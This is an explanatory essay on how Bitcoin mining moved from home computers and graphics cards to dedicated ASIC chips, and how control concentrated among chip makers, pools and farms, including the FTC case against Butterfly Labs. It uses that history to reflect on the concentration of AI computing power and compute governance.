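# Bitcoin mining's move from graphics cards to specialised chips, and what it suggests about the concentration of AI computing power

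## How Bitcoin mining works and where control of it can concentrate

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a bank or other central operator. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of its record of payments, called the blockchain. Mining is the computation people perform as they compete to add the next batch of payments to that record. When the network started in January 2009, an ordinary home computer could do this work. By 2014, only chips built for mining, and useless for anything else, could do it at a profit. This change raises the question of whether moving a computation to specialised hardware leaves fewer parties in control of it, or more. Specialised chips might let more people take part by making the computation cheaper, but they might also shut out everyone who cannot afford to design them or buy them early.

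The answer matters for AI policy because governments could oversee or restrict AI development through frontier compute, the large clusters of chips that companies use to train and run the most advanced AI models. This approach, which also covers the buildings that house the chips, is called compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can govern AI more effectively through hardware than through data or algorithms. An inspector can find a large data centre and count its chips, and an owner can keep people away from them, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The paper also stresses that very few firms make the chips. A government that wants reports of large training runs has fewer companies to deal with if only a few own the clusters. But the paper warns that controls on compute could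 themselves centralise power, so a regulator has reason to worry about concentration as well as to rely on it.

### The puzzle

A miner begins by gathering pending payments into a block. Software then reduces the payments to a single number using a hash function, which turns any data into a fixed-length number that looks random. Changing one character of the input produces an unrelated number. The software hashes each payment, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one 32-byte value remains, called the Merkle root.

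The Merkle root goes into an 80-byte block header. Bitcoin's developer reference, *Block Chain*, lists the header's six fields: a version number, the hash of the previous block's header, the Merkle root, the time, an encoded target, and a 4-byte number called the nonce. The nonce is there for the miner to change and carries no information.

The machine puts a value in the nonce, runs the header through the SHA-256 hash function, runs the result through it again, and treats the output as a number between 0 and 2²⁵⁶ − 1. If that number is no greater than the target, the miner has a valid block and broadcasts it. Otherwise, the machine changes the nonce and tries again. Miners rely on trial and error because SHA-256 is designed to be impossible to run backwards.

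A 4-byte nonce has about 4.3 billion possible values. *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) reports that the Antminer S9, a machine from the Chinese firm Bitmain, makes 13.5 trillion guesses a second, so it runs through every nonce in a third of a millisecond. The software then changes the time, or alters the special transaction that pays the miner, which produces a new Merkle root. After either change, the machine can try every nonce again.

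The target sets how hard the puzzle is, and Bitcoin expresses it through a number called the difficulty, D:

target = (65,535 × 2²⁰⁸) / D

Each guess therefore succeeds with a probability of about 1 in D × 2³². At the starting difficulty of 1, a block took about 4.3 billion guesses on average. A few ordinary processor cores, together making 7 million guesses a second, could make that many in ten minutes. By February 2026 the whole network was making about 10²¹ guesses a second (Cook, *Bitcoin mining difficulty*, 2026). A block still took about ten minutes, but needed around 6 × 10²³ guesses.

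The interval stays near ten minutes because the software resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, the number that two weeks should produce. Two weeks is 1,209,600 seconds, and the rule is

new D = old D × 1,209,600 / (seconds the last 2,016 blocks took)

Suppose miners double the network's hashrate, the number of guesses it makes per second. The next 2,016 blocks arrive in one week, the difficulty doubles, and blocks go back to one every ten minutes. A single reset can raise the difficulty fourfold at most, or cut it to a quarter. (A programming slip means the software takes its timestamps from 2,015 blocks and not 2,016, which skews the result very slightly.)

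This rule shapes the economics of mining hardware. The miner who finds a block receives newly issued bitcoins, plus fees from the users whose payments it contains. The number of new bitcoins per block started at 50 and halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years. It has been 3.125 since block 840,000. At 144 blocks a day, miners worldwide receive a total of 450 new bitcoins a day, however many machines they run. Fees add to this, but they depend on what users will pay, not on how fast miners hash.

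A faster mining machine doesn't increase the total number of bitcoins produced, except for the few extra blocks that arrive before the next difficulty reset, so its owner gains at the expense of other miners. Suppose ten miners with identical machines each earn 45 bitcoins a day, and one replaces its machine with one ten times as fast. That miner now has 10 of the network's 19 units of hashrate and earns about 237 bitcoins a day, while the other nine drop to about 24 each. Unless the price of bitcoin rises, they must upgrade too or their electricity bills will exceed their income. Once all ten have upgraded, each earns 45 again, and the network does ten times the hashing for the same reward.

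### Four kinds of hardware

SHA-256 processes its input in 64 rounds of additions, rotations and simple logic on 32-bit numbers. Each round needs the result of the previous one, which limits how far any machine can speed up a single hash. Mining hardware improves by computing many hashes at once and using less energy for each.

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in a personal computer, can run any program. It has a few powerful cores, and much of the circuitry in each handles irregular code by predicting which instruction comes next, reordering work and keeping data nearby. Hashing is regular, so most of that circuitry doesn't help. Taylor gives a speed of 33 million hashes a second for a high-end six-core Intel chip running above its rated speed.

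A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many simpler arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different data. Designers chose this arrangement for drawing pixels, but it works just as well for mining, with each unit trying a different nonce. AMD's Radeon HD 7970, a $450 card, reached 675 million hashes a second, about 20 times the CPU's figure. But because a GPU is programmable, it uses energy to fetch instructions, and it also has memory and graphics circuits that a miner pays for and never uses.

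A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of small logic blocks that the owner can rewire after manufacture to suit a particular job. Mining designs typically laid out the 64 rounds as separate stages in a line, so a new nonce went in at one end on every tick of the chip's clock and a finished hash came out at the other. At 216 million ticks a second, one chip made about 215 million hashes a second, and a board with four chips made 860 million on 39 watts. Taylor puts FPGAs at up to five times the energy efficiency of GPUs, but that board cost $1,060, and the electricity savings took a year or two to make up for the price.

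The wiring of an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is permanently fixed at the factory. The first mining ASICs kept the FPGA layout but improved on it because fixed circuits don't need the switches and spare logic that make an FPGA rewirable. One of them, from a Chinese venture called ASICMiner, was 40 times as energy efficient as AMD's card, even though it used a 130-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations older than the card's 28-nanometre process. Miners measure efficiency in joules per trillion hashes (J/TH), where lower is better. Taylor's figures work out at about 45,000 J/TH for the four-chip FPGA board and 98 for the Antminer S9. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) estimates an industry average of 28.2 for June 2024. A SHA-256 chip has no other use, so when it stops covering its electricity bill, the owner can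 only sell it to someone with cheaper power or scrap it.

Few computations would gain as much from specialised chips as Bitcoin mining does. Its hash algorithm, SHA-256, is part of the consensus rules that every copy of the Bitcoin software applies before accepting a block, so chip designers can count on it staying the same. Mining also needs almost no memory, so designers can fill the chip with hashing circuits instead of storage. Miners hash only the 80-byte header, however many payments the block holds, and because the nonce is at the end of the header, a machine can process the first part once and reuse the result. Each guess is also independent of the others, so chips working on different nonces don't need to communicate. This is why Bitmain could put 189 small chips in a machine the size of a shoebox, and why an owner can fill a warehouse with such machines without a fast network between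 them.

### Five layers of control

Calling mining "centralised" is vague unless we say what somebody controls. Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias (2022), in *SoK*, divide a blockchain into eight layers, from hardware to governance, and look in each for a party whose failure or misconduct could damage the whole system. The layers relevant to mining equipment are hardware, consensus (where mining happens) and geography. Across these layers, control can concentrate in five places: chip fabrication, machine making, machine ownership and pool operation, which are separate businesses, and geography.

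A foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, makes chips that other firms design. A dominant foundry can turn a designer away, raise prices, or put one customer's chips ahead of another's, though it does no mining and has no say over what goes into a block. Even a delay can harm a designer. Taylor counts foundry setbacks among the reasons Butterfly Labs, an American firm that took advance orders for mining ASICs in 2012, missed its delivery date.

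The machine maker designs the chips and sells or runs the machines built from them. It decides who receives a new model first, and may keep the early units for itself. Taylor calculates that, at the average growth in difficulty up to 2017, a machine earned about 57 percent of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months, so late delivery could wipe out the profit. A maker with most of the market also creates risks for the network. Ovezik and colleagues point out that a defect common to one maker's machines could disable a large part of the hashrate at once, and that a maker could hide a back door in its products.

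Control can also concentrate among the owners of farms, the industrial sites that house and power many machines. Each header contains the hash of the one before, so anyone who alters an old payment must redo the work for that block and every later one. The network accepts whichever valid chain contains the most work. The design proposed in Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008) therefore depends on honest miners adding work faster than an attacker can, and an owner with more than half of all hashrate would overtake them. Such an owner could pay for goods, take delivery, and then publish a chain that omits the payment, or could keep chosen payments out of the record indefinitely. The owner still couldn't take a stranger's coins, because spending them requires the stranger's digital signature. According to Bitcoin's developer guide, also titled *Block Chain*, someone with less than half of the hashrate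 still has a good chance of carrying out such an attack. Some farm owners also house other people's machines for a fee, and can cut their power or network connection without owning any hashrate.

A pool combines the hashrate of many miners and divides the reward among them, which suits people who prefer small, frequent payments to a rare large one. The pool's operator usually assembles the block, and members search for a nonce to complete it, often without checking its contents. The operator of a dominant pool could therefore use members' machines to censor payments or try to rewrite the transaction history. The operator could also cheat members of their share. A pool operator has less control than the owner of a mining farm, because members who notice abuse can switch to another pool.

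Control can also concentrate by location. A thousand unrelated owners in one country are all subject to the same government, which can ban mining, seize machines or order pools to refuse certain payments, and a failure of one electricity grid can stop them all. If half the world's hashrate shut down just after a difficulty reset, blocks would take 20 minutes and the next reset would be four weeks away. During that time, an attacker would need only half as many machines to outpace everyone else. Cook's chart of the network shows a dip in mid-2021, when China cracked down on mining.

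### Measuring concentration

Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with a single firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with many tiny firms scores close to zero. If all firms are the same size, the score is 10,000 divided by the number of firms, so ten firms give 1,000 and five give 2,000. In *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice describes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. These thresholds come from the 2023 U.S. merger guidelines, which Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* describes as still shaping enforcement.

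If four makers supply a mining network's machines, with shares of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for machine supply is 3,600 + 625 + 100 + 25 = 4,350, far into the highly concentrated range. If fifty farm owners each hold 2 percent of those machines, the index for ownership is 50 × 4 = 200. A single figure for "mining" would therefore hide either the concentrated supply or the dispersed ownership. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (Snyder, 2024) makes the general point that the result depends on how the market is defined, and cites Jeff Bezos telling Congress in 2020 that Amazon accounted for less than 1 percent of a $25 trillion market. Cambridge Judge Business School's survey gives Bitmain 82 percent of the actual machine market, enough by itself for a score above 6,700.

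The index doesn't show whether one mining pool controls more than half of the hashrate. A network of three pools with a third of the hashrate each scores 3,333. A network with one pool at 55 percent and 45 pools at 1 percent each scores 3,070, so the index rates it as less concentrated even though one operator has a majority. Ovezik and colleagues propose a cruder test that distinguishes the two networks. A system fails it if, at any layer, one legal person controls enough to break a property its users depend on.

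## 2009 to 2012: home computers, graphics cards and the first pools

Bitcoin often failed that test in its first year, when everyone mined on ordinary computers. Until December 2009 its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, frequently held more than half of the hashrate, mostly because few other people were mining. Blackburn, Huber and colleagues reconstructed this from the blockchain in *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization* (2022). A miner can use any number of addresses, so the researchers searched for signs that several belonged to one owner, such as patterns in the apparently random strings that the mining software produced. They checked their results against addresses whose owners had identified themselves on forums, and more than 99 percent agreed. By their count, 64 people or groups mined most of the bitcoins created before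 February 2011, when the price reached $1.

They also measured how often one miner found at least six blocks in a row. Luck produces some runs like this in any network, so they calculated how many equal-sized miners would produce as many runs as Bitcoin had. Excluding Nakamoto, they got about five. They found no evidence that anyone used a temporary majority to attack the network. Mining income became less unequal from mid-2010, as the price rose and thousands of small miners joined, but graphics cards arrived in the same months. The years of home mining are therefore a poor benchmark for judging the effects of later hardware.

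### What Nakamoto expected

Nakamoto never expected home mining to last. In an email to the thread *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* in November 2008, two months before the launch, Nakamoto predicted that running the network would fall to "specialists with server farms of specialized hardware". The reason was the volume of data rather than hashing speed. Another member of the mailing list had objected that every computer would need to receive most of the payments. Nakamoto replied that ordinary users could check payments with the block headers alone, about 12 kilobytes a day, and leave the full traffic to the specialists. On a network as busy as Visa's, that traffic would be about 100 gigabytes a day, which Nakamoto priced at $18 and didn't think prohibitive. In the original design, the computers that handled this traffic also did the mining, so specialists would take over mining too.

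In forum posts from 2010, Nakamoto anticipated at most 100,000 nodes and wrote in *Scalability and transaction rate* that the few remaining ones "will be big server farms". Nakamoto also wrote that year, in *Bitcoin minting is thermodynamically perverse*, that mining "should end up where it's cheapest", and gave the example of a home with electric heating, where a computer's waste heat replaces heat the owner would have paid for anyway. In *Potential disaster scenario*, Nakamoto added the examples of children running up their parents' power bills, employees using their employers' electricity, and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Nakamoto was right that cheap power would decide where people mined, but most of these examples would have spread the machines across many places.

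Graphics cards threatened to end home mining sooner than Nakamoto wanted. In December 2009, Nakamoto asked in the forum thread *A few suggestions* for a "gentleman's agreement to postpone the GPU arms race". Nakamoto argued that faster machines would only change who received the coins, and that newcomers could join more easily if they didn't have to worry about graphics drivers. In May 2010, the programmer Laszlo Hanyecz announced on the forum that he had mined with a GPU. Bitcoin Institute's *Laszlo Hanyecz recalls Satoshi's pushback on premature GPU mining* collects his later accounts of the private emails that followed. Hanyecz remembers that Nakamoto thought it inevitable that GPU clusters would "eventually hog all the generated coins", but didn't want it to happen sooner than it had to. Nobody has published the full correspondence, so the wording depends on Hanyecz's memory, though the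 view it expresses fits the public post.

### Graphics cards

The agreement didn't hold. Hanyecz and a miner known as ArtForz used private GPU software first. According to Taylor, anyone could download a version for Nvidia cards in September 2010, and one written in OpenCL, which also runs on AMD cards, a month later. AMD's $450 card computed 675 million hashes a second (MH/s), about 20 times as many as a good CPU. Nvidia's GTX 570 managed only 155 MH/s, so miners strongly preferred AMD. AMD therefore supplied much of the mining hardware, but it sold its cards through ordinary retailers, and a buyer needed only the skills to build a PC.

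The first people to have GPU mining software briefly had great power over the network. One early GPU user in Blackburn and colleagues' data could have carried out a majority attack during five separate six-hour periods in early October 2010. Each period covers about 36 blocks, too many to put down to luck. ArtForz's farm had 24 cards at its largest, according to *Adding the first GPU farm to the Computer History Museum?* (2014). Bitcoin Wiki's *ArtForz* puts his share of the network's computing power at about a quarter at one time and less than 1 percent later. These figures are community recollections, not measurements, but they fit the economics, because a lead based on software and shop-bought cards disappeared once other people could get both.

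### Rigs, warehouses and the short life of the FPGA

Once a card earned more than its electricity cost, its owner had a reason to buy another. Taylor describes the standard design that forum members settled on. They hung five GPUs in the open air above a cheap motherboard with very little memory, connected them with extender cables, and ran everything from one large power supply. Spreading the cost of the other parts over five cards made each hash cheaper.

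Heat and power soon limited mining at home. In *The Beast* (July 2011), PC Perspective tested a machine with five graphics processors on three cards. It drew up to 1,067 watts, strained the office air conditioning, and reached 103 °C. A house can supply and cool only a few such machines, so the successful miners generally moved to warehouses, which had plenty of air and cheap industrial electricity. Taylor shows one homemade data centre with 69 GPUs in a rack, cooled by 12 box fans and an air duct. At the 200 to 300 watts he gives for a card, the rack would have drawn about 14 to 21 kilowatts.

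Jeff Garzik, an early Bitcoin developer, had moved his mining out of the house even sooner. In July 2010 he was finding about one block a week on his home PC. By September he and his team had rented cheap office space in Minnesota and were finding several, according to *Cypherpunks* (Playsted, 2020). They paid a flat rate for electricity, so an extra card added nothing to the bill, and they cooled the room by opening a window.

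In China, some of the first miners already owned the equipment. Playsted's *Genesis* (2020) describes internet cafés full of gaming PCs and phone dealers who had bought powerful graphics cards to unlock imported Nokia phones. Shops had run out of some high-end cards, so these businesses had a head start even though anyone could in principle buy the hardware. Chun Wang, who later co-founded the pool f2pool, built a farm of about 100 GPUs. He mined 7,700 bitcoins between 2011 and 2013 and sold about 4,000 of them to pay for electricity. A miner who spends half his output on power has a strong reason to look for a cheaper supply, whatever kind of chip he uses. F2pool published both of the articles behind these accounts, and they rely on what participants remembered years afterwards.

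FPGAs, rewirable chips for which developers released open-source mining designs in June 2011, would have cut miners' electricity bills. But they cost more to buy than GPUs for the same hash rate, because GPU makers produced in far larger volumes and used newer manufacturing processes. The four-chip board cost about $1,230 per billion hashes a second, against $670 for the AMD card. If the card draws 200 watts and the FPGA needs a fifth as much energy per hash, then at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Taylor uses, the FPGA saves about $1.14 a day for each billion hashes a second. It would take roughly 500 days to repay the difference in purchase price. At 10 cents it would take about 1,000 days, so miners with cheap power had the least reason to switch.

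The first ASICs began mining in January 2013, about 580 days after those open-source designs came out. Only people who bought FPGAs in the first few months could have recovered the extra cost by then. Butterfly Labs sold a similar board for $599, which nearly closed the price gap, and Taylor believes energy costs would eventually have led FPGAs to replace GPUs. But in June 2012 the same firm started taking orders for ASICs, promising 20 to 50 times as many bitcoins per dollar as a GPU, which left little reason to buy an FPGA.

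### Why miners formed pools

As GPUs raised the difficulty, people mining with ordinary processors waited longer to find a block. Marek Palatinus, a programmer who posted as slush, had mined on three CPUs for several weeks without finding one. In the forum thread *Cooperative mining*, he proposed that owners of slow machines work together and share the reward. Bitcoin Wiki's *Slush Pool* dates the post to 27 November 2010.

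Part of slush's reasoning was wrong. He thought two slow computers working separately were worth less than one computer twice as fast, because they competed with each other. A forum member called ribuck pointed out that, at a given difficulty, a machine finds the same number of blocks on average whatever everyone else is doing. slush accepted that this was true in the long run, but replied that people would switch their machines off if they had to wait too long for any payment. Pooling could make small miners' income steadier, but not larger.

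Consider a miner with 1/100,000 of the network's hashrate. The network finds 144 blocks a day, so this miner finds 0.00144 a day on average, or one every 694 days. Rosenfeld (2011), in *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems*, models solo mining as a Poisson process, the standard description of random events that happen at a constant average rate. Over a year the expected number of blocks is 365 × 0.00144, or about 0.526, and

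P(no block in a year) = e^(−0.526) ≈ 0.59

The miner therefore has a 59 percent chance of earning nothing all year, a 31 percent chance of finding one block, and a 10 percent chance of finding more. After 694 days without a block, the expected wait is another 694 days, because each guess is independent of the ones before.

At the original reward of 50 bitcoins per block, this miner earns an average of 26.3 bitcoins a year, with a standard deviation of 36.3. If the miner joins a pool with a tenth of the network's hashrate, the pool finds about 5,256 blocks a year, and the miner, who does 1/10,000 of its work, receives 1/10,000 of the reward. The miner's average income is still 26.3 bitcoins, but the standard deviation falls to 0.36. Rosenfeld's general result is that a miner who supplies a fraction q of the pool's hashrate has q times the variance of mining alone. The standard deviation is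 therefore multiplied by the square root of q, which is 1/100 here. If the operator takes a 2 percent fee, average income falls to 25.8 bitcoins.

*Socially Optimal Mining Pools* (2017) notes that a miner who cared only about average income would mine alone and save the pool's fee. But irregular income makes it hard to plan, and Rosenfeld adds that a miner who goes months without a payment can't easily tell whether the equipment is working. The timing of the first pools fits this explanation. Taylor also dates them to November 2010, and writes that by then a high-end card took several months to find a block. That wait fits the end of 2011 better, when a 675 MH/s card needed about four months at the difficulty Rosenfeld quotes for December. One participant in slush's thread put the wait for a GPU owner at days. In late 2010 mainly CPU owners needed pools, and GPU owners came to need them as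 the difficulty rose. Even Garzik's Minnesota farm joined one after a week without a block.

A pool also has to stop members from claiming payment for work they haven't done. slush first suggested sending out test jobs with known winning answers, but nobody can know a winning answer without first doing the work to find it. ribuck's solution was to have members submit near misses, hashes that meet an easier target than the network's. Nobody can find many near misses without doing the hashing, and a member who finds a winning hash can't keep the reward, because the block names the pool as the recipient and changing the recipient would change the hash. In the same thread, Nakamoto called the description "spot on" and suggested ways to split the payments. Garzik later remembered Nakamoto as disliking the early GPU pools. slush answered in 2014 that Nakamoto had left the project before pools gained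 traction, and Nakamoto's forum post gives Garzik's version little support.

Pools that started small struggled to survive. Bluishcoder's *Bitcoin Pooled Mining* (2010) describes a server that found two blocks but closed on 17 December 2010 because so many members had left that finding the next block would take too long. The day before, slush's pool had found three blocks in its first 24 hours, according to Slush Pool's *Bitcoin mining since 2010*. slush's pool later introduced a 2 percent fee, which showed that a pool could be a business. Competitors such as Deepbit and BTC Guild appeared in spring 2011.

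Large pools had another advantage if they paid a fixed sum for every near miss, as some did, because the operator then absorbed all the luck. Rosenfeld calculates the reserve an operator needs to keep the chance of bankruptcy below δ, where B is the block reward and f the fee:

reserve = B × ln(1/δ) / (2f)

With a block reward of 50 bitcoins, a 2 percent fee and a 1 percent chance of ruin, a pool needs a reserve of about 5,760 bitcoins. This amount doesn't depend on the pool's hashrate, so a small pool needs the same reserve as a large one but collects fees more slowly.

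By September 2011 Deepbit had held over half of the hashrate "multiple times", according to Luke-Jr, a developer writing on the Bitcoin mailing list. theymos (2011), in *Alert System*, didn't dispute this, and replied that users would have received an alert if the pool had abused its position. This exchange took place 16 months before the first ASIC, and nearly three years before Hacking Distributed (2014) reported that another pool, GHash, had reached 51 percent. Playsted calls ASICs the catalyst for the dominance of pools, and they probably did strengthen it. A single early ASIC machine had more hashrate than Wang's whole farm, so anyone still using graphics cards had a much smaller share of the network and a much longer wait for a block. But miners were still using graphics cards when they formed pools to steady their income and moved into warehouses for power and cooling, so ASICs can't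 be the sole cause of either change.

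## 2012 to 2014: the first mining chips and the rush to sell them

When Butterfly Labs opened orders for mining ASICs in June 2012, it had no finished chip. It offered three machines: a $149 Jalapeno rated at 4.5 billion hashes a second (GH/s), a $1,299 Single rated at 60 GH/s, and a Mini Rig for about $30,000 rated at 1,500 GH/s. Buyers had to pay in full when they ordered. Taylor reports they sent more than $250,000 on the first day, about half the cost of the masks, the patterned plates from which a foundry prints each layer of a chip. The firm also had money from unnamed venture investors. In *Company Announces 65nm Chip for Mining Bitcoins, Funded with Venture Capital*, the blogger mrb reasoned from the cost of the chip that these investors must have put in at least a million dollars.

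Gavin Andresen (2012), then Bitcoin's lead developer, said that ASICs "were bound to happen if Bitcoin survived long enough", and that he wasn't worried about Butterfly Labs taking over the blockchain. But three Chinese founders started ASICMiner in early July, and Taylor says a key motive was to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier of mining ASICs and controlling the blockchain. A third venture, Avalon, grew out of the work of N.G. Zhang, who had become known for an FPGA mining board called Icarus.

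### Three ventures, three ways to pay for a chip

Avalon sold 300 machines on the Bitcoin forum before building them, at $1,299 each. The sale raised about $390,000, and mrb's *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race* puts the cost of designing the chip at $200,000 to $300,000. ASICMiner planned to mine with its machines instead of selling them. It raised about $160,000 by selling 163,962 shares through an online exchange called GLBSE, and promised to mine on the shareholders' behalf. GLBSE soon closed without warning, but ASICMiner kept paying dividends.

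| | Butterfly Labs | Avalon | ASICMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Prepaid orders and venture capital | Prepaid orders | Shares sold online |
| Process | 65 nm | 110 nm | 130 nm |
| First target date | October or November 2012 | 10 January 2013 | Early 2013 |
| First machines out | After 1 April 2013 | 30 January 2013 | 14 February 2013 |
| Energy use (J/TH) | About 6,000 | 6,700 to 9,100 | About 7,600 |
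| Business | Sold machines | Sold machines, then chips | Mined, then also sold machines |

Of the three firms, Butterfly Labs chose the most advanced process and finished last. Its chip used four to eight times as much power as the firm had expected, so the engineers had to redesign every machine around it. They had planned to put one chip in the Jalapeno but needed two to reach the advertised speed. Taylor also blames delays in packaging the chips and delays at Butterfly Labs itself. Avalon, by comparison, missed its date by 20 days.

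Jeff Garzik, the developer who had moved his graphics cards to an office in Minnesota, received the first Avalon. It ran at the advertised 66 GH/s and, by mrb's figures, earned about 11 bitcoins a day. At that rate it earned back its price of 108 bitcoins in ten days, though Gizmodo's *Digital Drills* gives the figure as nine days.

These machines added a lot of computing power relative to the network they joined. Miners were then receiving a total of 3,600 new bitcoins a day. A 66 GH/s machine earned 11 of them, which implies that the whole network ran at about 22 trillion hashes a second (TH/s). Avalon's first 300 machines added up to 20 TH/s, and Bitcoin Magazine (2013) reported that ASICMiner's first batch would exceed 12 TH/s. Two ventures with less than $600,000 between them could therefore more than double Bitcoin's hashrate in a few weeks. Avalon's machines went to as many as 300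 owners, but ASICMiner kept all of its own. ASICMiner's founders had set out to keep one firm from controlling the hardware, but the shareholders' newsletter *ASICMINER Weekly Write-up* (2013) estimated that by mid-July their company ran 30 TH/s, or 13.2 percent of the network.

ASICMiner then had trouble expanding its data centre and started selling hardware after all, first boards and later the Block Erupter, a single chip on a USB stick that initially cost 2 bitcoins. ASICMiner's shares reached 4 bitcoins each in October 2013, 40 times what the first investors had paid. Avalon sold two more batches of 600 machines, then more than a million bare chips in lots of 10,000, so other people could build mining machines without designing a chip. The business became Canaan, which was founded in 2013 and listed on Nasdaq in 2019, according to its *Company Profile*.

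### Why the delivery date decided the profit

A mining machine keeps its speed as it ages, but its share of the reward falls each time the difficulty rises. Taylor's 57 percent for the first three months follows from the average growth in difficulty, 1.137-fold every 14 days. If a machine earns E bitcoins in its first 14 days, it earns E/1.137 in the next 14, E/1.137² in the 14 after that, and so on. The series adds up to

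lifetime earnings = E × 1.137 / 0.137 ≈ 8.3 × E

Taylor's figure, 8.4, differs only by rounding. The share of that total earned in the first n periods is 1 − 1.137⁻ⁿ. Three months is about 6.5 periods, so

share earned in the first three months = 1 − 1.137^(−6.5) ≈ 0.57

The next three months bring about 25 percent, the three after that 11 percent, and the rest of the machine's life 8 percent.

If the machine arrives three months late, the buyer can't recover the lost 57 percent by running it for longer, because it starts at the difficulty an on-time machine would have reached by then. Its first three months bring in only the 25 percent that an on-time machine would have earned in its second three months. By the same formula, a month's delay cuts lifetime earnings by 24 percent and a year's delay cuts them by 96 percent. *Pricing ASICs for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2020) uses market data to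 value a later machine, the Antminer S9, and finds that a month's delay could cut its value by 30 percent.

People who ordered the first ASICs faced much faster growth than Taylor's average. Courtois (2014), in *On The Longest Chain Rule and Programmed Self-Destruction of Crypto Currencies*, found that the network's hashrate rose 1,000-fold in the year to April 2014, nearly doubling every month. If the hashrate doubles every month, a machine's income halves every month, so the machine can never earn more than twice its first month's income (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Courtois gives the example of a $5,000 machine that earns $2,000 in its first month. At a constant income it would pay for itself in two and a half months, but with monthly halving it earns only $4,000 in its whole life. A 1,000-fold rise in a year works out to 1.78-fold a month, which raises the machine's total to about $4,570, still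 less than its price. At that pace, a three-month delay reduced the machine's bitcoin earnings by 82 percent.

The price of bitcoin also rose steeply, reaching $1,242 in November 2013, which made many late machines look less bad in dollars. But someone who had bought bitcoins instead of a machine would have gained from the whole rise, so Taylor compares a machine's cost and earnings in bitcoins.

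Courtois estimates that miners spent perhaps $600 million on ASICs in the four months to April 2014, while all the bitcoins mined over the past year had been worth about $400 million at the time. The spending estimate is rough because it assumes everyone paid the retail price of one popular machine. Together, the buyers were also still earning about $60 million a month. Even so, the comparison suggests that many of the gains from specialised chips were going to the firms that sold them.

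### What makers could do with their position

A maker that took prepayments had its customers' money whether or not the chip worked, and every week of delay reduced the customers' earnings. The maker also knew how many machines it had sold, but its customers didn't, and Courtois notes that most manufacturers never disclosed their production. A buyer could look up the current mining difficulty, but the machine's profit depended on how many others would start mining at around the same time.

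The maker could also choose whom to supply first. According to Taylor, large mining operations negotiated to receive the first batches. Courtois mentions "privileged buyers" who could get machines of 1 to 3 TH/s many months before they reached the retail market, at the price ordinary customers were paying for 0.5 TH/s. At the average growth in difficulty, a buyer whose machine arrives three months after another buyer's earns 43 bitcoins for every 100 the other earns, even if both paid the same price on the same day. A maker could therefore help a few farms outgrow everyone else without owning a share in any of them.

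A maker could also mine in its own building with machines that customers had already paid for before shipping them. A machine would produce 24 percent of its lifetime bitcoins in the first month at the average growth rate, and 44 percent at the 2013 rate. Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin grows up, gets its own hardware* asked why anyone would sell such a machine. Butterfly Labs' explanation was that putting machines in as many hands as possible would make it very hard for anyone to take over Bitcoin. The post also suggested that buyers might have cheaper electricity, or that makers needed their money to pay for manufacturing, but didn't find any of these reasons fully convincing. The need for money explains much of Avalon's behaviour, since the first 300 orders paid for the chip, but it gives a maker much less reason to ship promptly once the chips have arrived.

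Chip makers had honest reasons to mine. Taylor points out that a firm running its own chips can design the chip, machine and building together. It doesn't have to deal with customs certification or technical support, and it can start hashing as soon as the chips arrive. It can also use chips that miss their advertised speed, while a maker selling to the public would have to spend valuable weeks tuning them. ASICMiner had most of these advantages and told its investors what it was doing. A conflict of interest arises when a firm mines and also takes customers' money for machines, because it can profit from delivering late.

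Courtois and Bahack (2014), in *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency*, list eight ways a maker or seller could exploit buyers:

- selling machines that don't exist;
- collecting money through a fake retailer;
- hiding how many machines customers have ordered, so that mining looks more profitable than it will be;
- holding back finished machines for as long as a year and mining with them;
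- advertising a power consumption the chip won't achieve, then blaming technical problems;
- staying vague about specifications and sending most customers an inferior product;
- building in a back door, so that a chip sold as using 3.2 watts per GH/s does the customer's work with 1 watt and mines secretly for the maker with the rest;
- deciding by lottery who receives a machine first, while secretly selling the winning places.

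The list includes both things that had happened and things that might. Courtois and Bahack name websites that took money for machines that didn't exist, but they give no example of a back door and say they believe most makers were honest. A back door would have been hard to detect, since the chip would need to contact its maker only on the rare occasions when it found a block. Hidden production was the more ordinary problem. Even if every maker described its own machine truthfully, buyers could still badly misjudge the difficulty they would face.

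### The case against Butterfly Labs

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took Butterfly Labs to court in September 2014. On 18 September a federal judge temporarily shut the company down and froze its assets. According to the FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), the company had told customers to expect delivery from October 2012, but had delivered no ASIC machines by 1 April 2013. In September 2013 it acknowledged that more than 20,000 customers who had paid in full were still waiting.

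In August 2013 Butterfly Labs began charging $2,499 to $4,680 for its next model, the Monarch, and described a December delivery date as "solid". In November, staff were telling each other that they hadn't reached tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the foundry. No Monarch shipped until at least August 2014. When the FTC announced the company's shutdown, it reported that a company representative had said the passage of time had left some machines about as effective as a "room heater".

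The FTC also alleged that Butterfly Labs had mined for itself with hundreds of customers' machines before shipping them. The company had said on its website that it didn't mine, because that "would be a conflict of interest". CoinDesk's *FTC* describes a court filing in which one former employee spoke of 500 machines in each of three "burn-in" rooms. Another said that tests lasted two days, when 10 to 30 minutes would have been enough. At Taylor's average rate, a machine would earn less than 2 percent of its lifetime total in two days, so a customer lost far more from waiting a year than from the burn-in. But the rooms kept refilling with new machines, so Butterfly Labs in effect had a continuously running mining farm that its customers had paid for.

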